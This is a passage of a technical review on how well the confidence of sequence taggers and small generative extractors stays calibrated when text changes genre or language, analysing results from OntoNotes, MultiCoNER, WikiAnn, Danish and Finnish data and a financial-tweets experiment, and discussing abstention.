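The errors on web text are much larger than the others, which Hashimoto and colleagues attribute to web text's distance from the source genre. They projected the token vectors of names onto a plane and found regions of web text that the source genre's training set hardly covers. They also cite research suggesting that models are more overconfident where training data is sparse.

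Missing labels are another possible cause. Weischedel and colleagues write that 85,000 of the roughly 300,000 words of English web text come from single sentences selected to cover more word senses. Pradhan and colleagues mention what are apparently the same sentences and say that annotators marked them for syntax and word sense. These sentences make up about 3,655 documents in the syntax layer, but the name layer covers only 3,637 English documents in total, including ordinary articles and transcripts, so at least some of the selected sentences have no name labels.

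Sentences without name labels are harmless if researchers leave them out of the test data. But if a conversion program labels every word in them O, it marks them as containing no names. Every name that the tagger correctly finds there then counts as a mistake, usually one made with high confidence.

It is unclear whether this happened in the 2024 experiment. The standard test set contains only documents that annotators also marked for coreference, and these documents have all the other layers, including names. If Hashimoto and colleagues used exactly that set, missing labels cannot explain their results. The sizes they report don't show whether they did, because they list the same numbers for telephone and web text, 1,634 development sentences and 1,366 test sentences. This is probably a copying mistake in the table, since the newswire tagger's error is 27.8 points on one test set and 60.3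 on the other, which makes the two very unlikely to contain the same text.

Some of the results are consistent with missing labels in the web text. The newswire tagger had an F1 of 46.5% on web text and a precision of at most 40%, so it predicted at least 1.4 times as many names as are labelled in the test data. The three stronger taggers have almost the same F1 on web text, between 45.7% and 46.9%, although they differ by much more on newswire. The labels, rather than the taggers, could be limiting F1. A tagger trained on web text would learn from similarly incomplete labels and become less confident in the names it predicts, which would fit its much lower error of 28.9 points.

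This explanation seems wrong, or at least incomplete. The selected sentences make up about 28% of the web text. If a tagger had a precision of 75% on properly labelled web text, and names were spread evenly, losing the labels for 28% of the text would lower its measured precision to 54%, not to 40% or less. Missing labels could lower it that far only if the test set contained an unusually large share of unlabelled names.

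The paper also reports an area under the precision-recall curve of 93.3% for the newswire tagger on web text. If missing labels caused most of the errors, many of the tagger's most confident predictions would count as wrong, because it would be about as confident of an unlabelled name as of a labelled one. The area could not then be so high. But 93.3% is also hard to reconcile with the ECE, since at most 40% of the predictions are right and most have high confidence. The two measures may not cover the same predictions.

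Labelling problems in OntoNotes are not limited to web text. *Annotation Errors and NER* (2024) searched the training, development and test data for suspicious name labels and corrected them by hand. Wrong labels can distort any of the errors above, but only the web column is so extreme that the conclusion depends on whether the labels are right. Until someone repeats the test on web sentences known to have name labels, the 57 to 60 points are weak evidence about genre shift. The other columns still show moderately worse calibration.

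### Danish tweets, Finnish hospital records and poetry

Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022), in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, tested two other changes of genre. They trained Danish NER taggers on news and applied them to tweets, and trained Finnish part-of-speech taggers on a standard treebank (a collection of grammatically annotated sentences) and applied them to hospital records, online forums, tweets and poetry. The text from the new genres consists of 109 sentences in Danish and 2,122 in Finnish.

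The comparison covers eight models for each language. Some are LSTMs, an older kind of network, trained from scratch. The others are versions of BERT pretrained on unlabelled text in that language. All errors are measured at the token level.

The ECEs are of little use for comparing models. In Danish, an LSTM with 93% accuracy and a BERT variant with 22% accuracy both have an ECE of 17.2 points on news. No model's ECE changes by more than 0.07 points on the new text in either language, even where accuracy falls by six points.

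They also report the adaptive calibration error (ACE), which varies more. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when the probabilities of all labels are sorted into bins that hold equal numbers of predictions. The table gives it on a scale from 0 to 1 for five of the models, first on the familiar text and then on the new text.

| Model | Danish accuracy (%) | Danish ACE | Finnish accuracy (%) | Finnish ACE |
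|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 93 → 92 | 0.16 → 0.10 | 75 → 69 | 0.40 → 0.38 |
| LSTM ensemble | 95 → 94 | 0.18 → 0.13 | 81 → 75 | 0.17 → 0.21 |
| Variational BERT | 94 → 89 | 0.20 → 0.22 | 87 → 81 | 0.14 → 0.18 |
| DDU BERT | 92 → 89 | 0.19 → 0.21 | 87 → 81 | 0.33 → 0.38 |
| SNGP BERT | 22 → 19 | 0.08 → 0.06 | 18 → 17 | 0.16 → 0.15 |

The ensemble averages several LSTMs. The three BERT variants estimate uncertainty differently. Variational BERT averages repeated predictions made with random parts of the network switched off, DDU BERT estimates how typical an input is of the training data, and SNGP BERT has a different output layer.

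SNGP BERT has the lowest ACE on Danish of all eight models, although it gets only about a fifth of the labels right. A low ACE, like a low ECE, therefore doesn't prove that a tagger is useful.

On the Danish tweets, ACE fell for six of the eight models and rose slightly for the other two, variational BERT and DDU BERT. This is weak evidence that calibration survives the move from news to tweets, partly because the test set is tiny. Most Danish tokens also lie outside any name, so a tagger can be highly accurate while finding few names. The LSTM ensemble is 95% accurate on news, but its F1, averaged equally over the labels, is only 0.33 on news and 0.25 on tweets.

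The Finnish results are more informative because the test set is larger and every word has a part of speech. For the four models with accuracy above 75% on the treebank, accuracy fell by five or six percentage points on the new text and ACE rose by 0.02 to 0.05. Most of the OntoNotes results changed in the same direction, but the sizes of the changes are not comparable, since ACE covers every label of every token and the OntoNotes errors cover only predicted entities.

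The Danish BERT models became less certain on unfamiliar text. Given a random tweet and a random news sentence, the best uncertainty measure for each of the three variants is higher for the tweet about 86% of the time. For the LSTM models the figure is between 50% and 65%, where 50% is chance. Confidence can therefore react to a change of genre, even though the newswire tagger's average confidence hardly changed across genres in OntoNotes.

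A model's uncertainty can show that a text is unfamiliar without showing which labels in it are wrong. Ulmer and colleagues also measured how well a model's uncertainty about each token agrees with its loss, a penalty that is high when the correct label gets a low probability. They used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. In Danish, τ fell from 0.56 on news to 0.25 on tweets for DDU BERT, but barely changed for the LSTM, from 0.50 to 0.47. In Finnish, τ fell by similar amounts for both models, from 0.39 to 0.26 for DDU BERT and from 0.29 to 0.19 for the LSTM, so the LSTM's advantage on new text may be specific to the Danish data.

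More training data made this agreement worse. Ulmer and colleagues trained models on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 Danish news sentences, and the uncertainty of DDU BERT on tweets was most closely related to its loss after training on the smallest set. They suspect that longer fine-tuning makes a pretrained model forget features that would have signalled uncertainty, but they did not test this. The result does not show that extra training data makes probabilities less accurate on a new genre, because it concerns the order of the uncertainties rather than calibration error. Larger training sets also improved the predicted labels and made it easier to tell tweets from news by the model's uncertainty, especially for the BERT models.

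## Does calibration survive a change of language?

Taggers trained on English usually have a higher calibration error in other languages. The increase is small for German but can exceed ten points for Arabic or Chinese. Most of the evidence comes from two experiments that used English as the only source language. Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested seven target languages, and Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested four.

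### Seven target languages

Jiang and colleagues applied their English taggers to German, French, Spanish, Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Chinese. They compared three multilingual encoders: multilingual BERT (mBERT), XLM-R base and XLM-R large. They also varied the amount of English training data, using the full dataset, 1,000 sentences or 100 sentences.

For part-of-speech tagging, the training sentences come from six English treebanks and the test sentences from Parallel Universal Dependencies (PUD), which contains the same sentences in every language. For NER, the training and test data come from WikiAnn, a collection of mostly short Wikipedia texts with labels for people, places and organisations.

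The main NER calibration errors seem to be measured per token, since the paper uses its span-based measure only for the comparison with a CRF. The NER figures may therefore look better than entity-level figures would, because tokens outside entities are easy to label. The table shows the results for XLM-R large, trained on the full data and with its confidences uncorrected.

| Tested on | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | Part-of-speech ECE (points) | NER F1 (%) | NER ECE (points) |
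|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.5 | 3.2 | 87.7 | 5.0 |
| German | 91.6 | 7.2 | 85.0 | 4.2 |
| French | 91.0 | 7.0 | 81.1 | 9.2 |
| Spanish | 91.2 | 7.5 | 80.4 | 10.5 |
| Russian | 91.2 | 7.7 | 77.3 | 8.8 |
| Hindi | 82.3 | 13.4 | 81.6 | 8.9 |
| Arabic | 84.6 | 12.4 | 68.7 | 17.0 |
| Chinese | 74.4 | 18.6 | 58.9 | 13.3 |

In part-of-speech tagging, the correlation between calibration error and error rate is above 0.99 across the eight languages. If the tagger is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which would be 99.6% in English and 92.9% in Chinese. Accuracy is 22 points lower in Chinese than in English, but confidence is only 7 points lower, far too small a drop to match the loss of accuracy.

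The link is looser in NER, where the correlation between ECE and 100 − F1 is 0.81. Chinese has a lower F1 than Arabic but also a lower ECE. One possible reason is that F1 scores whole names, while ECE seems to be computed on single labels. Some datasets label Chinese character by character, which gives each name more labels that can be wrong, so Chinese could have a low F1 even if most of its labels were right. The pattern also depends on the encoder. With XLM-R base, Chinese has a higher ECE than Arabic, at 19.2 points against 17.0.

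Jiang and colleagues conclude that models become less calibrated when applied to the target language. In their part-of-speech results, calibration error is higher than in English for all 63 combinations of encoder, training size and target language. In NER it is higher in 55 of the 63. The other eight are all German, which has a lower error than English in every setting except XLM-R base with full training data.

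### Parallel sentences and automatic labels

German might be an exception only because its NER test set is easier. When trained on 1,000 or 100 English sentences, two of the three encoders reach a slightly higher F1 in German than in English. WikiAnn contains different texts in each language, so its results reflect differences in topic, length and kinds of names as well as the effect of language.

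PUD avoids this problem. Because its sentences have the same content in every language, a tagger can't do worse in Chinese merely because the Chinese test set covers a harder subject. The part-of-speech results are therefore better evidence that language itself affects calibration. However, the English test sentences come from a different treebank than the training sentences, so even the English error of 3.2 points may partly reflect a small shift in the type of text. Parallel test sets also contain translations, and *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) warns that artifacts of translation distort comparisons between languages. Annotators may also have applied the part-of-speech labels differently across languages, even though the sentences are parallel.

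WikiAnn's labels also raise doubt because an automatic procedure produced them, largely from Wikipedia's links. Missing labels would make correct predictions count as mistakes, as may have happened with the OntoNotes web text. If this affects 5 of every 100 predictions, the ECE of an already overconfident tagger rises by 5 points, which is as large as the entire English error. If missing labels are more common in Arabic than in German, some of the difference between the two languages comes from the labels. The English training data has the same problem, so the tagger may also have learned to be confident in the procedure's mistakes.

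These doubts matter most for small differences. The 0.8-point difference between English and German could easily come from the labels or the choice of texts. Label quality would have to differ greatly to explain the 12-point difference between English and Arabic.

### Larger encoders and more training data

Jiang and colleagues write that larger encoders are usually better calibrated and that their error grows more slowly as the target language becomes more distant. The next table gives the average ECE over the seven target languages, calculated from their results.

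| Encoder | Part of speech, full data | 1,000 sentences | 100 sentences | NER, full data | 1,000 sentences | 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 12.3 | 12.7 | 11.0 | 10.9 | 13.0 | 18.2 |
| XLM-R base | 9.0 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 11.8 | 14.5 | 19.4 |
| XLM-R large | 10.5 | 11.1 | 9.4 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 19.9 |

A larger encoder does not consistently help taggers. XLM-R large is clearly better than XLM-R base when both are trained on 1,000 sentences. But in part-of-speech tagging with full data, the base version has a lower error in English and every other language except Hindi. In NER with full data, each version is better in four of the eight languages. With only 100 sentences, XLM-R large has the highest average NER error of the three encoders.

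The claim fits another of their tasks, natural language inference, much better. In this task, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and the average error over the target languages is 11.9 points for XLM-R large and 18.5 for the base version. The plot comparing how fast each encoder's error grows with distance covers only this task and dependency parsing, not part-of-speech tagging or NER.

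The amount of training data has a clearer effect on NER. For XLM-R large, the calibration error in Chinese is 13.3 points with full data, 14.8 with 1,000 sentences and 32.0 with 100. The English error also rises, from 5.0 to 7.5 and then 14.2. Most of the increase occurs between 1,000 and 100 sentences. F1 also falls most over that range, dropping from 55.6% to 35.8% in Chinese.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that part-of-speech tagging behaves differently. They suggest that the encoder learns most of what the task requires during pretraining, so a few examples are enough. In Arabic, XLM-R large has an accuracy of 84.6% whether it is trained on the full English data or on 100 sentences, but its ECE is 12.4 points with the full data and 7.8 with 100 sentences. The additional English examples made the tagger more confident in Arabic but no more accurate. Adding source-language data to improve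 a tagger for another language could therefore worsen its calibration.

Small differences between encoders call for caution. The researchers resampled the data ten times to test their corrections, but this resampling doesn't show how much the uncorrected error would change if they retrained the same tagger.

### Does a CRF help?

Jiang and colleagues report that adding a CRF did not improve calibration in either the source or the target languages, even though a CRF takes the dependencies between neighbouring labels into account and so might be expected to give more accurate probabilities. The row labels in their results are ambiguous, so the average ECEs below, taken over the seven target languages, follow the only reading that agrees with that statement.

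| Task and training data | Without CRF | With CRF |
|---|---|---|
| NER, full data | 8.9 | 11.3 |
| NER, 1,000 sentences | 12.8 | 12.5 |
| NER, 100 sentences | 16.3 | 18.7 |
| Part of speech, full data | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Part of speech, 1,000 sentences | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Part of speech, 100 sentences | 11.9 | 14.3 |

The NER errors here are over candidate spans, so they are not comparable with those in the earlier tables.

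With full data, the CRF barely changes the error for NER in English, raising it from 5.5 points to 5.9. In Chinese it roughly doubles the error, from 9.0 points to 18.3. This may be because the CRF learns which labels tend to follow each other in English and these patterns fit Chinese less well, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

The part-of-speech averages depend heavily on Chinese. With 1,000 sentences, the two versions have almost equal average errors over the other six languages, but their errors on Chinese are 25.8 and 39.3 points. The Chinese error is at least 25 points throughout this comparison, although it never exceeds 22 in the main results for any encoder or training size. The paper does not explain the discrepancy or name the encoder used in the comparison. The results therefore don't support adding a CRF to improve calibration, but they are too erratic to show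 that it does harm.

### Event extraction from English to Arabic

Errors are much larger in event extraction. Besides ACE, Jiang and colleagues used BETTER, a similar task with more detailed event types. The table lists errors separately for the tagger that finds the spans and the step that gives each span a type, again after training in English. Each cell gives the English figure, then the Arabic one.

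| Task and encoder | F1 (%) | ECE for finding spans (points) | ECE for typing spans (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, mBERT | 58.6 → 19.1 | 21.4 → 72.6 | 12.7 → 20.5 |
| ACE, XLM-R | 58.2 → 26.7 | 36.8 → 67.4 | 11.3 → 13.8 |
| BETTER, mBERT | 35.3 → 18.5 | 32.9 → 58.4 | 17.9 → 23.7 |
| BETTER, XLM-R | 36.2 → 23.7 | 39.8 → 57.3 | 14.6 → 21.1 |

Most of the increase in error comes from finding the spans. With XLM-R on ACE, the error in finding spans rises by 31 points in Arabic, while the error in assigning their types rises by less than 3. A system that shows users only its confidence in the type would hide most of the problem.

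Jiang and colleagues attribute the large errors to the difficulty of the tasks, but the way they measured the error probably contributes too. For the tagging step, they counted only the labels that mark part of a span, which excludes the many easy tokens outside spans. The NER figures in the first table seem to include those tokens. So the gap between Arabic NER (17 points) and Arabic event spans (67 points) doesn't show how much harder event extraction is. The comparison between English and Arabic within each row doesn't have this problem.

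### MultiCoNER and its hidden change of genre

Hashimoto and colleagues used the same encoder and entity-level measure as in their genre experiment. They trained on 15,300 English sentences from the MultiCoNER dataset, which has six entity types, and tested on a random sample of 10,000 sentences per language.

The test data also differs from the training data in genre. The training set consists almost entirely of Wikipedia sentences, with only about 100 questions and search queries (Malmasi, Fang and colleagues, 2022, *MultiCoNER*). The test sets contain far more questions and queries, and their share varies by language. The table shows the uncorrected results alongside the make-up of the full test sets.

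| Tested on | F1 (%) | ECE (points) | Questions and queries in the test set | Wikipedia sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 68.8 | 28.3 | 54% | Original |
| German | 64.9 | 31.3 | 54% | Machine-translated |
| Spanish | 63.5 | 31.2 | 54% | Original |
| Hindi | 37.3 | 46.8 | 82% | Machine-translated |
| Bangla | – | 49.6 | 88% | Machine-translated |

The English figure is therefore not a true in-domain result. An XLM-R tagger that Malmasi and colleagues trained on the English data had an F1 of 78.9% on Wikipedia sentences but 62.7% on the whole English test set. Part of the 28.3 points in English probably comes from the unfamiliar questions and queries. Wrong labels are unlikely to explain most of the 28.3 points, since a check of 400 sentences found 94% of the labels accurate, although it covered only English Wikipedia text.

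The error is about 3 points higher on both German and Spanish than on English. This increase is small compared with the 11 points by which the newswire tagger's error rose on English magazines. All three languages have the same mix of genres, so the comparison with English is reasonably fair.

The Hindi error is 18.5 points above the English one, but the mix of genres could account for much of the difference. Suppose the tagger had an ECE of 10 points on Wikipedia sentences and 44 on questions and queries, in every language. With equally many predictions per sentence and overconfidence throughout, the English mix would give 28 points and the Hindi mix 38. Genre alone would then explain about half the increase. The paper doesn't report errors by genre, so the true share is unknown.

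F1 scores also suggest that the Hindi test set is hard, even for a tagger trained on Hindi. Malmasi and colleagues trained taggers on each target language, and the Hindi tagger reached an F1 of only 47.8% on the Hindi test set, 15 points below the English tagger on the English test set. In the zero-shot experiment, the gap between the two languages is 31 points, though the encoders differ.

Whatever the cause, the English tagger's confidences are of little use in Hindi as direct estimates of how often it is right. If the tagger is overconfident in every bin, at most 53% of the names it predicts in Hindi can be right, because its average confidence can't exceed 100%.

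### Distance, pretraining text and shared vocabulary

Jiang and colleagues observe that calibration is generally better in languages closer to English, on a scale based on how people learn foreign languages. They deliberately did not calculate a correlation. In part-of-speech tagging, calibration error is lower for German, French, Spanish and Russian than for Hindi, Arabic and Chinese. But in NER, XLM-R large has a lower error in Hindi than in French or Spanish, which are much closer to English.

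Research on other tasks also links distance to calibration. *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models* (2022) covered four multilingual benchmarks and, according to *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), found more miscalibration in languages that are structurally distant from English or have few resources. The benchmarks mostly covered languages with plenty of data, and Swahili was the least well supported, so they provide little evidence about the many smaller languages that such encoders can process.

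The amount of pretraining text is a second explanation. Hashimoto and colleagues note that the encoder had seen the most text in English, followed by German, Spanish, Hindi and Bangla, and that calibration follows roughly the same order. But the errors in German and Spanish are practically identical, so the pattern is only that English does best, German and Spanish fall in the middle, and Hindi and Bangla do poorly. The share of questions and queries in the test sets fits that pattern just as well.

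They also suggest that shared vocabulary may help. Encoders split words into smaller pieces, and earlier research found that NER transfers better between languages that share more of these pieces. An English tagger might recognise parts of a German name but nothing in a Hindi one. The results for Russian are hard to explain this way because it is written in Cyrillic. Its part-of-speech error with XLM-R large is almost the same as that of Spanish (7.7 and 7.5 points), and its NER error is lower.

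Capital letters could also matter, since English taggers rely on them to spot names and Hindi, Arabic and Chinese have none. But this difference can't explain the MultiCoNER results, because Malmasi and colleagues converted all the text to lower case.

None of the experiments varies one of these factors while holding the others constant, but across the results, calibration is worst where accuracy falls most. *Shared Doubt* (2026) reports something similar for large language models that answer questions, using a probe (a small classifier that estimates whether an answer is correct) trained in one language and applied in another. How well the probe's calibration carried over depended on how similar the model's accuracy was in the two languages, rather than on the distance between the languages. This suggests that distance affects calibration indirectly, by lowering accuracy, but nobody has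 shown this for taggers.

Testing the calibration of taggers trained on each target language would help to separate the effects of difficult text from those of poor transfer, as it did for genres, but neither of the two main experiments includes such a test. *DeformAr* (2025) examined separate NER models for Arabic and English and found that the English model was more confident on most entity labels, so confidence can differ between languages even without transfer.

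How well calibration transfers from languages other than English is also unclear. In *Shared Doubt*, transfer to the most distant language was consistently the hardest, but transfer in the opposite direction was not necessarily as hard. An English tagger's poor calibration in Hindi therefore does not imply that a Hindi tagger would be as poorly calibrated in English.

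## Can calibration error stay low while confidence stops separating right from wrong?

Calibration error can stay low on a new genre even when confidence does little to separate right predictions from wrong ones. The clearest example for taggers is a financial experiment that Zheng and colleagues published in August 2026. Their BERT tagger's F1 fell by two-thirds from company filings to tweets. Its expected calibration error (ECE) did not rise, but its error-detection AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.62, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

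### From filings to news and tweets

Zheng and colleagues trained the tagger on 1,014 sentences from financial agreements that companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They tested it on 299 more such sentences, 300 sentences of financial news and 300 tweets on general topics. They repeated the training with three random seeds. An entity's confidence is the average probability of the labels on its words. An entity counts as correct only if its boundaries and type are both right.

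| Tested on | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) | ECE (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filings | 66.7 | 74.2 | 70.3 | 10.2 | 0.92 |
| Financial news | 39.1 | 37.6 | 38.3 | 7.1 | 0.63 |
| Tweets | 35.2 | 18.4 | 24.1 | 7.4 | 0.62 |

Average confidence can differ from precision by at most the ECE, so it was between 56% and 77% on filings, between 32% and 46% on news, and between 28% and 43% on tweets. Confidence fell along with precision, which kept the ECE low.

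It is unclear why this tagger became so much less confident. It was trained on little data, so it may never have learned to give most labels a probability close to 1. Zheng and colleagues also describe temperature scaling as an optional step for this tagger, and the published ECEs don't show whether it was applied.

The ECEs are less certain than the AUROCs. The precision and recall figures imply that the tagger predicted between 310 and 330 entities in each test set. If a perfectly calibrated tagger had 31 predictions in each of ten bins, chance alone would give it an ECE of 6 or 7 points. The ECEs on news and tweets could therefore be mostly noise, and the drop from 10.2 points doesn't show that calibration improved. An AUROC of 0.63 from 310 predictions has a standard error of about 0.03, so the 0.29 fall in AUROC between filings and news is far too large to be chance.

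The cause of that fall is harder to establish, because the test sets differ in more than genre. Organisations make up 19% of the names in the filings and 47% of those in the news, and the training set contained only 175 organisations. Annotation also differs between the collections. Zheng and colleagues dropped 2,179 of the 2,807 tweets because they contained other types of entities. When they kept all the tweets and ignored the extra entities, the AUROC was 0.65, so this filter does not explain the result.

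### How confidence can be accurate and uninformative

An invented example with 100 predictions on each text gives similar figures.

| Text | Predictions | Confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 60 | 0.95 | 57 |
| Source | 40 | 0.25 | 10 |
| Target | 50 | 0.52 | 26 |
| Target | 50 | 0.28 | 14 |

Confidence matches accuracy in every row, so the ECE is 0 on both texts. Average confidence and accuracy both fall from 0.67 to 0.40. But the AUROC falls from 0.88 to 0.625, because the target confidences are closer together and each group contains many correct and many wrong predictions.

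A reviewer who checks the 40 doubtful predictions on the source finds 30 of the 33 errors. On the target, checking the 50 less confident predictions finds 36 of the 60 errors and leaves 24 among the 50 unchecked predictions. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that judge other models' answers, relies mainly on the Brier score and a logarithmic loss and treats ECE as secondary, to avoid rewarding a model that gives every prediction the same confidence.

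The AUROC over all 200 predictions from both texts is 0.81, because the source predictions are both more confident and more often right. A company that tests its tagger on a mixture of filings and news could therefore miss that confidence does little to separate right predictions from wrong ones within the news.

In an older experiment on question answering, mixing had the opposite effect. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained a BERT model on questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on an equal mix of such questions and questions from another dataset. Among answers with a probability of 0.6, about 80% were right on the familiar questions but only 45% on the others. Ranking all answers by probability therefore placed too many wrong answers to unfamiliar questions near the top. With this ranking, the model could answer 48% of the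 mixture while keeping 80% of its answers right. A perfect ranking would have allowed 75%. Ranking the answers with a separate error-prediction model, trained partly on questions from a third dataset, allowed 56%.

The fall in AUROC for Zheng and colleagues' tagger is a different problem from the failure in Kamath and colleagues' 2020 experiment, although Zheng and colleagues call them the same. In the 2020 experiment, confidence wasn't comparable between familiar and unfamiliar questions. Kamath and colleagues note that this doesn't imply a poor ranking within the unfamiliar questions. When the two kinds of questions weren't mixed, the error-predicting model did barely better than the raw probabilities. They conclude that the probabilities work well there, although both methods could also be equally poor. The financial experiment scored news and tweets separately, so its low AUROCs do reflect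 a poor ranking within each.

### The reverse pattern in OntoNotes

In Hashimoto and colleagues' 2024 OntoNotes experiment, expected calibration error (ECE) changed much more than ranking, which they measured by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The newswire tagger's AUPRC fell only from 97.8% on newswire to 93.3% on web text, while its ECE rose from 11.7 to 60.3 points.

ECE and AUPRC can even rank two genres in opposite order. The telephone tagger had a worse ECE on web text than on newswire (46.4 points against 39.1) but a better AUPRC (89.6% against 81.3%).

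These figures are weaker evidence about ranking than AUROC would be, because AUPRC also depends on how many predictions are right and the 93.3% on web text fits poorly with the ECE. Across languages, AUPRC and ECE mostly worsened together. From English to Hindi, AUPRC fell from 93.0% to 82.0% and ECE rose from 28.3 to 46.8 points.

Calibration and the ability of confidence to separate right from wrong can also worsen together. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) found this in image classifiers when testing whether a model that recognises broad categories, such as dogs or fungi, can handle kinds it has never seen. On one image collection, a network's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 60.7%, but its average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%, and its ECE rose from 2.5 to 21.7 points. On this and similar collections, the AUROC fell by 0.15 to 0.18.

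### Confidence from a generative model

Zheng and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5, a small language model with 0.5 billion parameters, on the same filings. It reads a sentence and writes a list of names and types in JSON, a structured text format. Its F1 was 37.4% on filings, 22.6% on news and 26.7% on tweets. They compared five ways to calculate its confidence:

- Sequence probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities of all output tokens.
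- Token probability is the arithmetic mean of the same probabilities.
- Span probability is the geometric mean over the tokens of one entity's name.
- Type probability is the geometric mean over the tokens of its type.
- Self-consistency is the share of five additional outputs, generated with some randomness, that contain the same name with the same type.

| Confidence | AUROC, filings | News | Tweets | ECE, filings (points) | News | Tweets |
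|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 51.2 | 59.3 | 58.6 |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 53.1 | 61.5 | 61.1 |
| Span probability | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 36.2 | 40.7 | 37.0 |
| Type probability | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 50.6 | 53.3 | 57.3 |
| Self-consistency | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 11.6 | 12.0 | 10.0 |

Sequence probability detects errors best on filings but does worse than span probability on both new texts. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the brackets and field names of the JSON format cause this. The model gives these tokens a probability near 1 whatever the sentence contains, and they outnumber the tokens that carry information. Span probability excludes them. Type probability is close to chance at detecting errors on all three texts.

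Self-consistency is by far the best calibrated of the five, and its AUROC barely changes between texts. But on news and tweets, its reliability curve turns down in the highest bin, where users would trust it most. Entities with the most agreement were right less often than those with somewhat less. Zheng and colleagues inspected the outputs and found that the model kept marking prominent capitalised words as people or organisations in all five samples. A rule that accepts only unanimous entities would let these mistakes through, even though the ECE is only 10 to 12 points.

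Larger language models can also give consistent answers that are wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined repeated answers to graduate-level science questions. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of the answers sampled from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. A smaller model from the same family was consistent less often but about as accurate.

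Zheng and colleagues conclude that under shift the weaker generative model gives a more useful estimate of uncertainty than BERT. The evidence for this is thin. They counted the generative model's prediction as correct if the name and type were right, without checking the name's position in the sentence, while BERT had to mark the exact words. They also computed each model's AUROC only on its own predictions, so the two models had different errors to detect.

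A version with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with only one seed, doesn't show the same advantage on tweets. Its span probability had an AUROC of 0.64 there, against 0.62 for BERT, whose results varied by about 0.05 between seeds. Zheng and colleagues write that sequence probability again deteriorated most in this larger model, but their figures show a larger drop for span probability. Its AUROC fell from 0.82 on filings to 0.64 on tweets, while that of sequence probability fell from 0.76 to 0.64. Which of the two degrades less on unfamiliar text may therefore depend on the model.

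### What abstention can achieve

Selective prediction uses the confidence ranking to keep the system's most confident predictions and leave the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of predictions kept, and risk is the share of those that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the confidence threshold changes. If confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones, risk falls as coverage shrinks.

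Even a perfect ranking has limits, which Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, express as a formula. If a share a of all predictions is correct, the best possible accuracy at coverage c is

accuracy(c) = 1 if c ≤ a, and a / c if c > a.

A model that is right 40% of the time can at best be right on 67% of its predictions at 60% coverage.

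Zheng and colleagues plotted risk against coverage for whole sentences, using the 0.5-billion-parameter model. They counted a sentence as wrong if it contained any extraction error, and used the confidence of its least certain entity as the sentence's confidence. On filings, keeping the 40% of sentences with the highest span probability reduced the risk, the share of kept sentences that were wrong, from 34.3% to below 2%. On news, the risk fell from 58.8% to between 15% and 25% when only a small share of sentences was kept. On tweets, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and no confidence measure yielded a usefully large subset with few errors.

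Sentences without names make the result on filings look better than it is, because they count as correct when the model extracts nothing. The model made no errors on about 196 of the 299 sentences but extracted only about 102 correct names, so at least 94 of the 196 sentences contained no names. The most confident 40%, about 120 sentences, may consist largely of such cases. Identifying sentences that need no review saves work, but it reveals little about the extracted names.

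The error rate on tweets is so high that even a perfect ranking could keep only 5% of them, about 15, without error. Tweets are also at a disadvantage in this test because they contain about two names each, while the filings and news have about one per sentence. The actual ranking was poor too, with an area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) of 0.92 to 0.95. A random order would give about 0.95 and a perfect one about 0.80.

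Selecting individual entities gives different results. The table shows precision with span probability as the confidence, and the last column is calculated from the formula.

| Tested on | All entities (%) | Most confident 60% (%) | Same coverage, perfect ranking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings | 40.5 | 56.4 | 67.5 |
| News | 30.7 | 40.8 | 51.2 |
| Tweets | 30.8 | 42.7 | 51.3 |

Span probability achieves more than half of the possible improvement on filings and tweets, and about half on news. It therefore still ranks individual entities quite well on tweets, but a precision of 43% is too low for automatic use. Abstention also removes many invented names. The least confident third of entities contained 67% of those that did not appear in the text on tweets, but only 39% on news.

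For BERT, Zheng and colleagues report the benefit of abstention only on filings. They recommend first checking whether a text is too unfamiliar, sending it to a person if it is, and using confidence thresholds only on the rest. They did not build or test this check.

A badly calibrated model can still benefit from abstention if it tends to give correct predictions higher confidence than wrong ones. In *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition* (2026), a confidence threshold chosen on validation data mostly raised F1 by 1 to 6 points on separate test data. For GLiNER-medium, a badly miscalibrated extractor, the gain was 13 to 14 points on two of the datasets. But the validation and test data came from the same datasets, so these results don't show that a threshold would work on a new genre.

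Correcting the probabilities after training does little to improve a poor ranking. Rabanser and Papernot show that corrections which only stretch or compress the confidence scale rarely change the order of predictions. Some other corrections make the ranking worse. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), histogram binning, which replaces the confidences in each bin with a single value, gave the best ECE overall but lowered the AUROC in most cases. It leaves only about ten distinct confidence values, so predictions in the same bin can no longer be ranked against each other.

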